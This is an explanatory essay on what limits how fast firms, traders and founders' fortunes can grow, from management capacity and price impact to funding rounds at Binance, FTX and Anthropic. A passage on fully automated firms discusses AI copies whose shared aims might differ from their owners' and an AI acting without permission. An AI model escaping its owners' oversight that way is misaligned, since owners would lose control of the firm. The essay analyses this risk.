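Esade's *Can companies grow too fast?* describes a study by Ringov, Asija, Joseph and Szulanski, who used ten years of records from thousands of outlets in a US franchise chain. When the chain opened new outlets, existing ones became less likely to follow its standard routines, because area managers were busy with the openings and monitored the others less. Managers with more experience of openings handled both jobs better, though the two still conflicted. A Pizza Hut manager in earlier research also complained that a new restaurant took "a disproportionate amount of management time" compared with an existing one.

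In the formula, experience reduces the managers' time that each opening takes, which raises the ceiling on growth. A chain opening its thousandth nearly identical restaurant can therefore grow faster than a firm of the same size that does something new each time. Franchising doesn't remove the limit entirely, because somebody still has to supervise the franchisees.

People Express, a low-cost American airline, outgrew its management. It began flying in April 1981 with three planes, and by 1985 its revenue was close to $1 billion a year. It had few layers of management and relied on a closely knit staff who rotated between jobs, which worked less and less well as the airline expanded. Service got so bad that passengers nicknamed it "People Distress". Late in 1985 it bought Frontier Airlines, a unionized, full-service carrier with a very different way of working. Frontier went bankrupt in August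 1986, and a larger rival, Texas Air, took over People Express within months.

It is hard to know how much of this to blame on growth. In 1985 American Airlines began matching People Express's fares on seats it would otherwise have left empty, while still charging business travelers full price. People Express would have faced this competition even if it had been better managed.

### Buying firms instead of hiring

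A firm that buys another gets a team of managers who already know how to work together. In principle this avoids the training limit, but the two firms still have to combine their accounts, pay scales and procedures, which only people who know the firms can do.

The evidence conflicts on which effect is stronger. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues calculate that in the Swedish data, a 10-point increase in growth through acquisition raised the next year's organic growth by 0.84 points. In their own Dutch data, the same increase lowered it by 0.09 points. The Dutch effect turned positive for acquisitions made two to four years earlier, and over four years a 10-point increase raised organic growth by a total of 0.21 points. Profits rose only in the fourth year.

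Lucini-Paioni and colleagues attribute the difference partly to firm size. The typical Dutch firm had about 13 employees and the typical Swedish one 42, and small, young firms are less likely to have people who know how to merge two businesses. The Dutch buyers were also usually hiring at the same time, so the same managers had to handle both the hiring and the merger. Among the Dutch firms, buying a business in a moderately related industry worked best, but only by a small margin. Firms that had grown by at least 20% a year for three years gained more from their acquisitions than others did. Better managers may explain this, but a group chosen for fast growth would tend to show good results anyway.

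In the Dutch data, the benefit to the buyer's own growth is slight and takes two to four years to appear. That is far too slow to matter for a firm trying to double every few months, which would have to keep buying before it had absorbed its earlier purchases.

### Communication

Even with enough trained managers, a large group has more to coordinate than a small one. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and 200,000 make about 20 billion.

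Suppose each person has to spend a share c of working time keeping up with each colleague. The time left for other work is 1 − c(n−1), so the team's total output, measured in full-time workers, is

n × (1 − c(n−1))

If each person spends 1% of their time coordinating with each colleague, output is highest at around 50 people, who together do the work of about 25. Adding more people reduces output, and at 101 nobody has any time left to work.

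Real organizations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. In a hierarchy where everyone but the head has one boss, n people need only n − 1 links, but information has to travel through more people. If each manager has ten subordinates, a company of 200,000 needs seven levels, so a report from the bottom takes six steps to reach the top. If each step preserves 80% of what matters, only about a quarter arrives. A firm can give subordinates more freedom so that less information has to travel, but then it must trust their judgment, so it again needs people who know the firm.

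### If a firm could copy its workers

Every step of Penrose's argument relies on the fact that people's experience can't be duplicated. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, imagines a company without this limit, staffed entirely by AIs that can do basically anything a person can do. The company could copy its best engineer, skills and judgment included, as many times as its computers allowed. It could also copy a whole team known to work well together. Patel suggests replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

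Copying AI managers would bring h in the formula g = s/h close to zero. The firm pays to train one manager, and each copy starts with the original's knowledge. The number of experienced managers could then double as fast as the firm could double its computing power, and the Penrose effect would no longer limit the firm's growth.

Patel also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on why exceptional companies haven't taken over every market by cloning themselves. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied the way DNA can, so a company can't reproduce its culture elsewhere and often fails even to preserve it at home. A company made of software could do both. It could send a copy of itself into each new industry, keep the versions that did well and copy those again.

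Patel also expects AI workers to communicate better. Copies could exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words, and a central AI could absorb what all of them had learned. In the team model above, better communication means a much lower c. If c falls from 1% to 0.01%, the best team size rises from about 50 to about 5,000, and the team's output rises about a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. Further growth would need another cut in c or a hierarchy.

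Patel was only 25% confident that this picture is roughly right. It also describes AIs more capable than today's. Today's AIs may do some jobs very well and others badly, so a firm could copy one a million times and still lack whatever the original couldn't do. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues more cautiously predict that AI will loosen the limit on ordinary firms by helping human managers solve problems and coordinate.

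### What copying leaves in place

Copies of one AI tend to make the same mistakes. If n advisers each estimate something with an error of variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

v × (ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

As n grows, this falls toward ρv but never below it. With a ρ of 0.5, a million advisers are no more accurate than two independent ones. This limit matters little for work that a firm can check easily, such as code it can test, but a great deal for strategy, where a copy that reviews a bad plan may well approve it for the same reasons that another copy proposed it. The firm could lower ρ by training its copies differently or showing them different evidence, and Patel expects them to specialize. But workers who differ more have more to explain to each other, so lowering ρ is likely to raise c.

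Doubling the number of copies may not double useful output, because copies make correlated errors and must spend effort communicating. The most informative test would measure how much a team's output rises each time the number of AI agents doubles, with computing power per agent held constant. If output nearly doubled each time on ordinary business tasks, up to thousands of agents, that would be strong evidence for Patel's view. If the gains shrank quickly, that would mean coordination still limited growth, even with unlimited copying.

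Copying also doesn't supply knowledge that the original never had. A copy of a manager who knows how to sell shoes in Ohio still wouldn't know what sells in Osaka. Patel accepts that industry-specific knowledge and data would become a firm's main protection against competitors. General Motors could clone the equivalent of Tesla's engineers but wouldn't have Tesla's driving records. An AI firm could collect such knowledge quickly where it can run trials at the same time, for example by testing a hundred prices in a hundred towns in one month. It would gain much less where each trial depends on the result of the last. Twelve successive product revisions that each need a month of customer reactions would take a year, however many copies the firm has.

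A very large firm would also find it harder to tell when it was wrong. Branwen argues, and Patel agrees, that internal planning can be more efficient than a market in the short run but needs correction from an outside measure of success, such as profit and loss. That measure is unbiased but slow. If a firm doubles every three months and needs a year to learn whether a strategy is profitable, it will be 16 times as large by then. Patel therefore doesn't think one giant firm would inevitably take over the whole economy, although better coordination should make firms much larger than they are now.

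The limits so far come from errors and from the time it takes to learn about the world, so they would affect any AI. Human control of the firm adds another limit. Patel argues that conflicts of interest inside the firm would disappear if all its workers were copies with the same aim, but that the conflict between the firm and its shareholders would get worse. The AIs running the firm would know everything about it, and the shareholders would know roughly nothing. If the original AI's aims differed from the owners', every copy's aims would differ in the same way, and no employee would be left to object.

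Owners who want to prevent this have to keep the firm under people who understand it and can approve its plans. Those people are experienced managers in Penrose's sense, and the firm can't copy them. If one twentieth of the work still had to go through them at human speed, the firm could work at most 20 times faster, however quickly the AIs did the rest. The owners could relax this limit by approving plans they didn't understand, and competition from less careful firms would push them to do so. The limit wouldn't apply to an AI acting without its owners' permission.

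## Trading edges and the limits of market size

A trader who can forecast prices needs no factories or customers, and very few employees. Jane Street, a New York trading firm, took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 with only 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That is about $11 million per employee. Profits arrive as cash, which can fund the next trade. Hiring and management limit a trader's growth less than the trader's own orders do, because those orders move prices, and larger orders move them further. Without this effect, the best traders would own most of the world's assets by now.

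### The square-root law

Suppose a fund wants to buy $50 million of a company's shares. At any moment only a few people are offering shares near the current price, so the fund splits its order into many small ones and buys over hours or days. Each purchase uses up some of the cheapest shares on offer, and the price creeps up. Traders call this movement price impact. Its average size roughly follows a square-root law:

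I ≈ Y·σ·√(Q/V)

Here Q is the total size of the order, V is the value traded in that market per day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and Y is a constant near 1. If σ is 2% and V is $1 billion, a $10 million order moves the price by about 0.2% and a $40 million order by about 0.4%.

*Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) lists earlier studies whose exponents ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, so the law could have differed between markets. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested this in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, using eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across 2,299 samples, each covering one stock in one of two periods, the exponent averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071, and the constant Y averaged 0.84. When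 they applied their method to simulated markets with an exponent of exactly 0.5, they got the same average exponent and nearly the same spread, so most of the variation between real stocks is probably noise.

Sato and Kanazawa also measured the exponent separately for 1,293 active traders and again found an average close to 0.5. The same law therefore seems to hold for traders with very different strategies, although the constant varied, so some may pay less than others. One weakness is that the records don't show which small orders were parts of the same large one, so Sato and Kanazawa assumed that consecutive orders in the same direction from one trader were.

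The results of a smaller American test are consistent with them. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructed 1,012 large orders in Apple's shares and found an exponent of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.66) and a constant of 0.69.

Most of the evidence covers orders between roughly 0.01% and 10% of a day's volume. Below that range, impact probably grows in proportion to order size, which makes tiny orders cheaper than the square-root law implies. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives such a switch from theory, with linear impact for slow trading and square-root impact for faster trading. The law is also less reliable for orders close to a whole day's volume, which are rare.

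Researchers disagree about why the law holds, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) acknowledges. The cause affects how much an AI could save by disguising its orders. If prices rose only because other traders guessed that the buyer knew something, good disguise could avoid most of the cost. If the buying itself pushes up the price, disguise helps much less. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports the second explanation with Tokyo data in which even the small pieces of a large order follow a square root, once the market has had time to absorb them. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) disputes a recent explanation that treats an order's average impact as equal in size to the random spread of prices.

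### The best order size

Suppose a trader expects to gain e on each dollar traded, before costs, and pays an average impact cost of k√Q per dollar. The profit on an order of size Q is then

P = eQ − kQ^1.5

The gain rises in proportion to the order, but the total cost rises faster. Profit peaks where an extra dollar adds as much cost as gain, which is where e = 1.5k√Q. The best order size is therefore

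Q = (2e/3k)²

At that size, costs take two-thirds of the gain and the trader keeps eQ/3, or 4e³/(27k²). Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so a trader with twice the edge earns eight times as much.

The stock in the earlier example has a daily volatility of 2% and a volume of $1 billion. If a trader's edge is 0.2% and k = σ/√V, the best order is about $4.4 million, or 0.44% of the day's volume, and it earns about $3,000. An order of $10 million breaks even, and a larger one loses money. This value of k is somewhat pessimistic, because if the price climbs gradually along a square-root path, the average purchase costs only two-thirds of the final move. With that correction and Tokyo's average Y of 0.84, the best order is about $14 million and earns about $9,400.

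The table uses the simpler value of k and assumes one such opportunity on each of 250 trading days, with no reinvestment during the year.

| Trader's capital | Profit in a year | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | about $4,800 | 48% |
| $100,000 | $45,000 | 45% |
| $1 million | about $340,000 | 34% |
| $4.4 million | about $740,000 | 17% |
| $44 million | about $740,000 | 1.7% |

The trader with $44 million earns no more than the one with $4.4 million, because the extra money sits idle. A strategy's capacity is the amount beyond which more money earns nothing extra. In the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^b, b starts near 1 for a small trader and falls to 0 at capacity, so wealth then grows by the same dollar amount each year. Borrowing doesn't help at that point, since the trader already has all the money the strategy can use.

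The trader can raise the limit by using the same edge in more markets. With a thousand similar stocks, the trader could invest $4.4 billion and earn about $740 million a year, if the forecasts worked equally well in all of them.

Holding each position for longer also raises capacity but slows growth, so the strategies that compound fastest tend to reach their capacity first. Prices typically move about ten times as far in 100 days as in one. If forecasts are equally accurate relative to the size of the move, the edge rises from 0.2% to 2% per trade. The most profitable order becomes 100 times as large and earns 1,000 times as much. Since the trade lasts 100 times as long, the trader makes ten times as much per day. But a trader with little money can make only two or three trades a year, and that money grows by about 5% a year instead of about 65% with daily trades and daily reinvestment.

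### The Medallion fund

The best record in trading belongs to Medallion, a fund run by mathematician James Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies. Its computers pick trades from statistical patterns in prices. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, without a single losing year. Money growing at that rate doubles every 16 months. The fund charges annual fees of 5% of assets and 44% of profits. Fortune (2017) reported an average annual return of 40% since 1988, presumably after those fees.

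Medallion has been closed to outside money since about 2005. *Why Renaissance Closed Medallion at $10bn* (2026), from the finance newsletter Quant Enthusiasts, puts the fund's size limit at roughly $10 billion and reports that it pays out its profits every year. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) also reports the payouts but gives the fund's size as only $3.5 billion. That figure may be old, since Medallion was already about that large in 2000.

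The limit on a fund's size greatly reduces how much it can earn. If $10 billion grew at 66% a year for 20 years, it would pass $250 trillion, more than the value of all the shares on the world's stock exchanges. Even at 40% it would reach more than $8 trillion. A fund that earns 66% but stays at $10 billion and pays out its profits makes the same $6.6 billion every year before fees, or $132 billion over the 20 years.

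Renaissance's employees hold most of the fund and would presumably like to earn 66% on a larger sum. Yet they take the money out every year, which is good evidence that a larger fund would earn much less per dollar. They then have to invest the payouts elsewhere, at more ordinary returns.

Renaissance also manages much larger funds for outsiders. Institutional Investor quotes the finance professor Bradford Cornell, who found the returns of two of them "relatively mundane". The firm used many of the same people and computers for these funds, but couldn't or didn't extend its edge to the larger sums. A limit on how much money its best strategies can profitably trade would explain this, though Renaissance also has an obvious reason to save its best ideas for the fund its employees own.

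### Borrowing to grow faster

A small trader is nowhere near capacity and could borrow to grow faster. Let m be a portfolio's expected yearly return above the interest rate, s its yearly volatility and L its leverage, meaning its total investments divided by the owner's own money. Its long-run growth rate, above the interest rate, is approximately

g = L·m − L²·s²/2

The first term is the extra return from borrowing. The second is the damage from volatility, which grows with the square of leverage because large losses are hard to recover from. A fund that loses 50% has to gain 100% to break even. Growth peaks at L = m/s², where it equals (m/s)²/2. With an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 20%, the best leverage is 2.5 and growth is 12.5% a year. At a leverage of 5, growth is zero, and above that the fund shrinks in the long run, even if its forecasts are good.

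The ratio m/s, the Sharpe ratio, therefore limits how fast money can compound. At a ratio of 2, which is exceptionally good, money could double about every four months. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that mathematics limits how fast a portfolio can compound and that a return far above the limit should worry investors.

Heavy borrowing caused both the rapid growth and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). John Meriwether, a former bond trader at Salomon Brothers, started the fund in 1994 with a little over $1 billion. His partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. LTCM looked for nearly identical bonds whose prices had drifted apart, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. The price gaps were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.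 Returns after fees were about 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996, which doubled its investors' money in two years.

By 1997 other firms were making the same trades, the gaps had narrowed, and LTCM's return fell to about 17%. It returned $2.7 billion to investors but kept most of its positions. That left it with about $4.7 billion of capital and $125 billion of assets, so a loss of less than 4% on the assets would wipe it out. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt, frightened investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. LTCM lost 44% that month. Its positions were too large to sell without pushing prices further against itself, and firms that had copied its trades were selling too. In September, 14 banks and brokers took it over for about $3.6 billion in a deal that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged. They later got their money back with a small profit,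 so many of the trades were probably sound, but LTCM had borrowed too much to wait for them to pay off.

The hedge fund Situational Awareness had a similar year in 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set it up to bet on the growth of AI. It had $1.5 billion in October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). Noqta, a small news site relaying CNBC, gives a peak of $45 billion and a return of about 439% through June 2026. That return seems to cover only the first half of the year, since Fortune (2026) reports that the fund fell 67% in July and was still up 80% for the year. If so, an investor's money doubled about every two and a half months during those six months, faster than Anthropic's revenue. The fund grew even faster because new investors joined.

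Noqta also reports that the fund's leverage was close to four times. When AI stocks fell in July, lenders demanded their money, and Aschenbrenner sold most of the fund's public shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund company. Fortune reports that the shares sold for more than 10% below the market price and that the fund had $10 billion left afterwards. Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund "came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us" (quoted in Sen and Saini, 2026). The finance professor Aswath Damodaran blames conviction, which leads investors to concentrate and borrow until a bad month can ruin them, according to the summary in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026).

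Much of the $45 billion was paper wealth, and the discount roughly measures the cost of selling a large part of such a fortune quickly. The fund's record is poor evidence of a forecasting edge, because a concentrated, leveraged bet on a rising industry can produce the same returns through luck.

### Imitation and decay

A trading edge also shrinks when other people find it. Rivals can hire a firm's former employees or look for the same patterns in public prices. When they buy before the first trader does, they raise the price that trader has to pay.

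The formula for the best order size also applies to n traders who receive the same forecast and each choose their most profitable order, given what the others do. Together they buy more than would maximize their combined profit, which falls to eQ/(2n+1), where Q is now their total order. In the example above, one trader earns about $3,000, two earn about $1,300 each, and ten earn about $86 each. The ten together make less than a third of what one would have made alone, and most of the value of the forecast goes to whoever sold to them at the higher price.

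The finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this decay in 97 stock characteristics that academic papers had found to predict returns. Between the end of the period each paper studied and its publication, returns from these predictors were 26% lower than in the paper. After publication, they were 58% lower. Some of the original results were flukes, which probably accounts for most of the first drop, while the further drop suggests that readers traded on the findings. Because the maximum profit grows as the cube of the edge, it falls by about 93% when the edge falls by 58%.

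Imitation would be a particular problem for an edge that comes from a widely sold AI model. A thousand customers who asked the same model for forecasts would tend to place the same trades, which would leave them in a worse position than the ten traders. A company that kept its model private could coordinate all its copies as a single trader and avoid competing with itself.

### How trading firms get larger than Medallion

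Jane Street's revenue nearly doubled two years in a row, from about $10.6 billion in 2023 to $20.5 billion in 2024 and $39.6 billion in 2025. By mid-August 2026 it had already taken in more than $40 billion for the year, despite losing about $15 billion in July (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Citadel Securities, a rival that shares an owner with the hedge fund company Citadel, made a record $15 billion in net trading revenue in the first nine months of the year (Eastmoney, 2026, *城堡证券前九个月净交易收入达创纪录的150亿美元*).

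Both firms are market makers: they offer to buy and sell at almost any time and earn the small difference between the two prices. A fund like Medallion usually pays for price impact, whereas a market maker can earn money from the impact of other people's orders. It can do this in thousands of markets at once, so its capacity is much higher. Its revenue still depends on how much others trade and how much they will pay to trade quickly, and adding capital does little to raise either.

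Jane Street's 2025 revenue also includes gains on long-term investments, and the firm was an early investor in Anthropic. Sen, writing for Reuters in April 2026, reported that Jane Street has no outside investors and also holds positions for weeks or months, like a hedge fund. It had also invested in Situational Awareness. eFinancialCareers, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the stake had grown from $2.5 billion to $10 billion and accounted for up to $7 billion of the July loss. Jane Street's doublings therefore partly reflect rising prices for AI companies, which makes it hard to tell how fast its trading edge has compounded.

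### What a far better forecaster would change

An AI that forecast prices much better than anyone else would have a larger edge in each market and a usable edge in more markets. It would also have a higher Sharpe ratio, so it could borrow more safely and grow faster while it was small. With a ratio of 3, its money could in theory double in less than two months, until market capacity limited its growth. But better forecasts wouldn't make any market deeper, so depth would limit the AI's orders as much as a person's.

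In the profit formula, profit grows with the cube of the edge, so this limit is less strict than Medallion's record might suggest. A stock with a daily volatility of 2% moves by about 1.6% on an average day. A forecaster that always knew the next day's price would therefore have an edge of 1.6% instead of 0.2%, and its profit would be 512 times as large, or about $1.5 million a day from one stock and nearly $380 billion a year from a thousand of them. Perfect foresight is impossible, but the calculation gives a rough ceiling on the profit from daily trading in those stocks, well above what any trading firm has ever earned.

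The forecaster probably couldn't get near that ceiling. Its best order would be 28% of the day's volume in every stock, beyond the range in which the law is well tested. Other traders would also have to lose the $380 billion each year. Market makers who keep losing to a better-informed trader widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdraw from the market, so V would fall and k would rise. Other firms would try to work out the forecaster's strategy and trade ahead of it. Their speed would matter a great deal, because an AI that earned even a tenth of the ceiling for two years would have about $76 billion, enough to start growing by other means.

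### AI models trading real money

There is little public evidence on how AI models perform as independent traders. The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1, an American AI research lab. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Nof1 gives each of several leading models real money to trade in live markets without human help, and publishes the gains and losses.

In the first season, held in the fall of 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, with OpenAI's GPT-5 in last place. On average, the models lost more than a quarter of their money.

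Such a short contest can't distinguish skill from luck. Over 17 days, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9 for its gains to stand out clearly from chance, and a trader with an excellent ratio of 2 would need about a year. The heavy losses are a little more informative, since they suggest the models took far too much risk. Newer models are much more capable, so even that finding may be out of date. The contest also couldn't measure capacity, because $10,000 is too little to move prices noticeably.

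Better evidence may exist inside trading firms, but a firm whose AI had a large edge would lose much of it by publishing the results. So public tests probably understate what the best trading systems can do. An unusually capable system would be more likely to show up first in a private firm's profits, as Medallion's edge did.

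## Fortunes built on outside investment

Unlike the wealth of Medallion's owners, which came from profits they had already made, most of the large fortunes that grew fastest come from investors valuing a company on the profits they expect it to make later. A founder can therefore be worth billions before the business has earned much.

Suppose investors are sure that a new firm will pay its owners $1 billion a year forever, starting eleven years from now. If they want a return of 10% a year, the firm is worth about $3.9 billion to them today. If they instead give it a 10% chance of succeeding, it is worth about $390 million. A good product test that raises the chance to 50% immediately lifts the value to $1.9 billion, even though the firm hasn't earned anything yet. Hiring and construction can't slow this kind of growth, because investors can change their minds before the firm builds anything.

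### How a funding round makes a fortune

Most new firms sell shares in rounds. In each round, the firm issues new shares at a price agreed with its investors. Everybody then values the old shares at that price, including those of a founder who has sold none. The table shows this for an imaginary founder who starts with all 10 million shares of a firm.

| Round | Price per share | New shares | Money raised | Value of the firm | Founder's share | Founder's stake |
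|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 2 million | $10 million | $60 million | 83% | $50 million |
| 2 | $20 | 3 million | $60 million | $300 million | 67% | $200 million |
| 3 | $100 | 3 million | $300 million | $1.8 billion | 56% | $1 billion |

The fall from 100% to 56% is called dilution. Selling new shares at a fair price doesn't immediately reduce the value of the founder's stake, because the firm receives cash worth as much as the shares. If each round sells a fraction d of the enlarged firm, and the firm's value grows m-fold from one round to the next, the value of the founder's stake grows by a factor of m(1−d). A founder who sells a fifth of the firm each time gains if its value rises by more than 25% between rounds. After the third round this founder is a billionaire on paper but hasn't received any of the $370 million that investors paid in.

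The firm spends that money on growth, which supports the price at which it next sells shares. If each dollar spent adds k dollars of yearly revenue, and investors pay M dollars for each dollar of yearly revenue, then each dollar spent adds kM dollars to the firm's value. With a k of 0.5 and an M of 20, the firm can sell $1 of shares, spend it, and be worth $10 more. At a 10% profit margin, the same dollar would earn only 5 cents a year in profit and take 20 years to recover.

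Selling shares to pay for growth stops making sense when kM falls below 1, which happens here if investors will pay less than twice yearly revenue. M depends on investors' opinions and can collapse in a week, so a firm that relies on new investment can stall much faster than one that funds growth from its profits.

### Binance

Changpeng Zhao built one of the fastest fortunes on record while giving up very little ownership. He opened the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in July 2017, after raising about $15 million by selling the public a new token called BNB. Binance soon became the largest exchange of its kind. In January 2022, four and a half years after the launch, Bloomberg estimated Zhao's wealth at $96 billion. Fortune (2022) reports that Bloomberg assumed he owned 90% of Binance and that the company had revenue of at least $20 billion in 2021, so Binance had already taken in a lot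 of cash.

No large sale of shares had set a price for Binance, and estimates of its value varied widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022), in *Binance’s founder, who accumulated as much wealth as Mark Zuckerberg*, puts the company's value at $300 billion and Zhao's fortune at $74 billion, although a 90% stake at that valuation would be worth $270 billion. Trading then slumped, and by October 2023 Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune had fallen to $17.2 billion (Fortune, 2023).

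Binance gained part of its edge by ignoring the law. The IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023) describes how Binance let people trade with only an email address and never reported a suspicious transaction. Zhao knew that identity checks would drive some customers away, and told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". In November 2023, Binance and Zhao both pleaded guilty. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the profit it had made from American users. Zhao resigned and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world’s largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023), agreed to a personal fine of $50 million. He served four months in prison and later received a presidential pardon.

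Zhao kept the shares, and in 2026 Forbes estimated his fortune at $110 billion, more than before his guilty plea. Zhao disputes this figure and puts Binance's revenue at about $5 billion, not $16 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Is CZ Really Richer Than Bill Gates?* (2026). If he is right, a similar calculation would value his stake at less than a third as much.

How much he could spend is even less clear. Stocktwits cites an analysis firm that could trace only about $1.06 billion of cryptocurrency to him. FinanceFeeds' *BNB Rally Pushes CZ’s Net Worth Past $75B, Forbes Ranks Him 23rd* credits him with 64% of all BNB in circulation, then worth $75.8 billion. Both figures can be right only if most of his tokens sit in accounts that the firm hasn't linked to him. He also couldn't sell them all near the market price, because the other holders would have to almost triple what they own to buy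 them.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried got rich faster than Zhao, then lost everything. He opened FTX, a rival exchange, in May 2019. Investors valued it at $18 billion in July 2021 and at $32 billion in January 2022. The second valuation was about 32 times FTX's 2021 revenue. Forbes estimated that Bankman-Fried's wealth peaked at about $26 billion, less than three years after he opened the exchange.

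Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which secretly borrowed billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. About 40% of the firm's $14.6 billion in assets was FTT, a token that FTX had created and that few outsiders would have bought in such quantities. Four days later, Zhao announced that Binance would sell its own FTT. The token's price soon fell by more than three-quarters, and customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, with some $8 billion of customers' money missing. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

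In a run like this, withdrawals lead to more withdrawals. If an exchange holds only half of what it owes, the first customers to withdraw get everything and the last get nothing, so anybody who suspects a shortfall has a reason to withdraw immediately. An exchange that has the money can survive. A month later, Binance's customers also withdrew about $6 billion in three days, and Binance paid them.

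The usual checks had failed for three years. Accounting firms had approved the accounts of FTX's main businesses, and professional investors had put in about $1.8 billion. But no outsider had examined FTX and Alameda together, and the missing money showed up only when the two were compared. FTX's new managers later found that Bankman-Fried had received about $2.2 billion in payments and loans, much of it customers' money. That was roughly a twelfth of his peak fortune.

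The FTX group had paid $500 million for shares in Anthropic, which its bankruptcy managers sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. At Anthropic's current price, those shares would be worth tens of billions, several times the original shortfall. Like Long-Term Capital Management, FTX owned assets that would have recovered if its creditors had waited.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's business is much better documented. It has published accounts and quarterly revenue of about $17 billion. It was worth $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion, according to *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast* (Garfinkle, 2026). If the $965 billion includes the new money, that round diluted earlier shareholders by only about 7%.

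Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company and some existing shareholders had sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that the first public trade, at $111.50, briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and that the price closed at $97.17. Cameron's closing value of $1.27 trillion looks too low, since a 13% fall from $2 trillion leaves about $1.75 trillion. Five days after the debut, the shares were at $81.91. By December 4 they had climbed to about 45% above the offer price, according to a Fortune article on OpenAI's slowing revenue growth.

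At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion, or about 19 times its run-rate revenue at the end of October. The multiple had been about 20 in May, so the rise in value since then came from higher revenue, not from investors paying more for each dollar of it. But paying 19 times revenue makes sense only if Anthropic keeps growing quickly and eventually makes large profits, so most of the $1.5 trillion depends on results it has yet to achieve.

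Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares and kept about 237 million, or 1.3% of the company, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Each founder's remaining stake was worth $26 billion at the first trade, $19 billion five days later and about $28 billion at the December 4 price. After many rounds of dilution, some investors own more than any founder, including the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

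The founders can't sell again for about 180 days, and then only 29% of their shares. Employees could sell a tenth of theirs on the first day. Such restrictions stop insiders from selling too many shares at once while only a small part of the company trades, in this case roughly 5% at first. The rules were stricter before the listing. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, relays Anthropic's warning that any sale without its approval would be void.

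Dilution usually reduces founders' control as well as their ownership, since each share normally carries a vote. The imaginary founder in the table would lose the majority by selling a little over 2 million more shares. Anthropic's founders have avoided this so far. Anthropic gave a special share to a company they own, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust elects most of the board, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Few founders could get such terms, because investors accept them only when they badly want the shares.

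### The largest fortune, then and now

Elon Musk became the first person worth $1 trillion in June 2026, when SpaceX sold shares to the public. His fortune peaked at $1.32 trillion on June 16, then fell to $957 billion within eight days and to $684 billion by early August (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*). In October it was back at $1.04 trillion. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, 24 years before the peak, but most of the growth came late. He was worth about $27 billion at the start of 2020, so his fortune doubled about every 14 months on average until the peak.

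The share price behind that fortune came from the sale of about 4% of SpaceX. The company sold $75 billion of shares at a total valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to The US News' *Musk tops $1 trillion net worth after record SpaceX debut*. The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world’s first trillionaire* (2026) put Musk's own stake at about $866 billion. To sell it all, he would have needed buyers for more than eleven times as many shares as SpaceX sold in that offering, which was the largest in history up to that point.

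Musk's fortune is also very large by historical standards. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* compares leading businesspeople from 11 technological waves in America over 150 years, from railways to the internet. It puts the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's peak wealth at about 1.5% of US GDP, and Henry Ford's at well over 1%. Musk's $1.04 trillion is more than 3% of current US GDP, which is about $32 trillion. An Anthropic founder with $28 billion has the equivalent of less than 0.1% of GDP.

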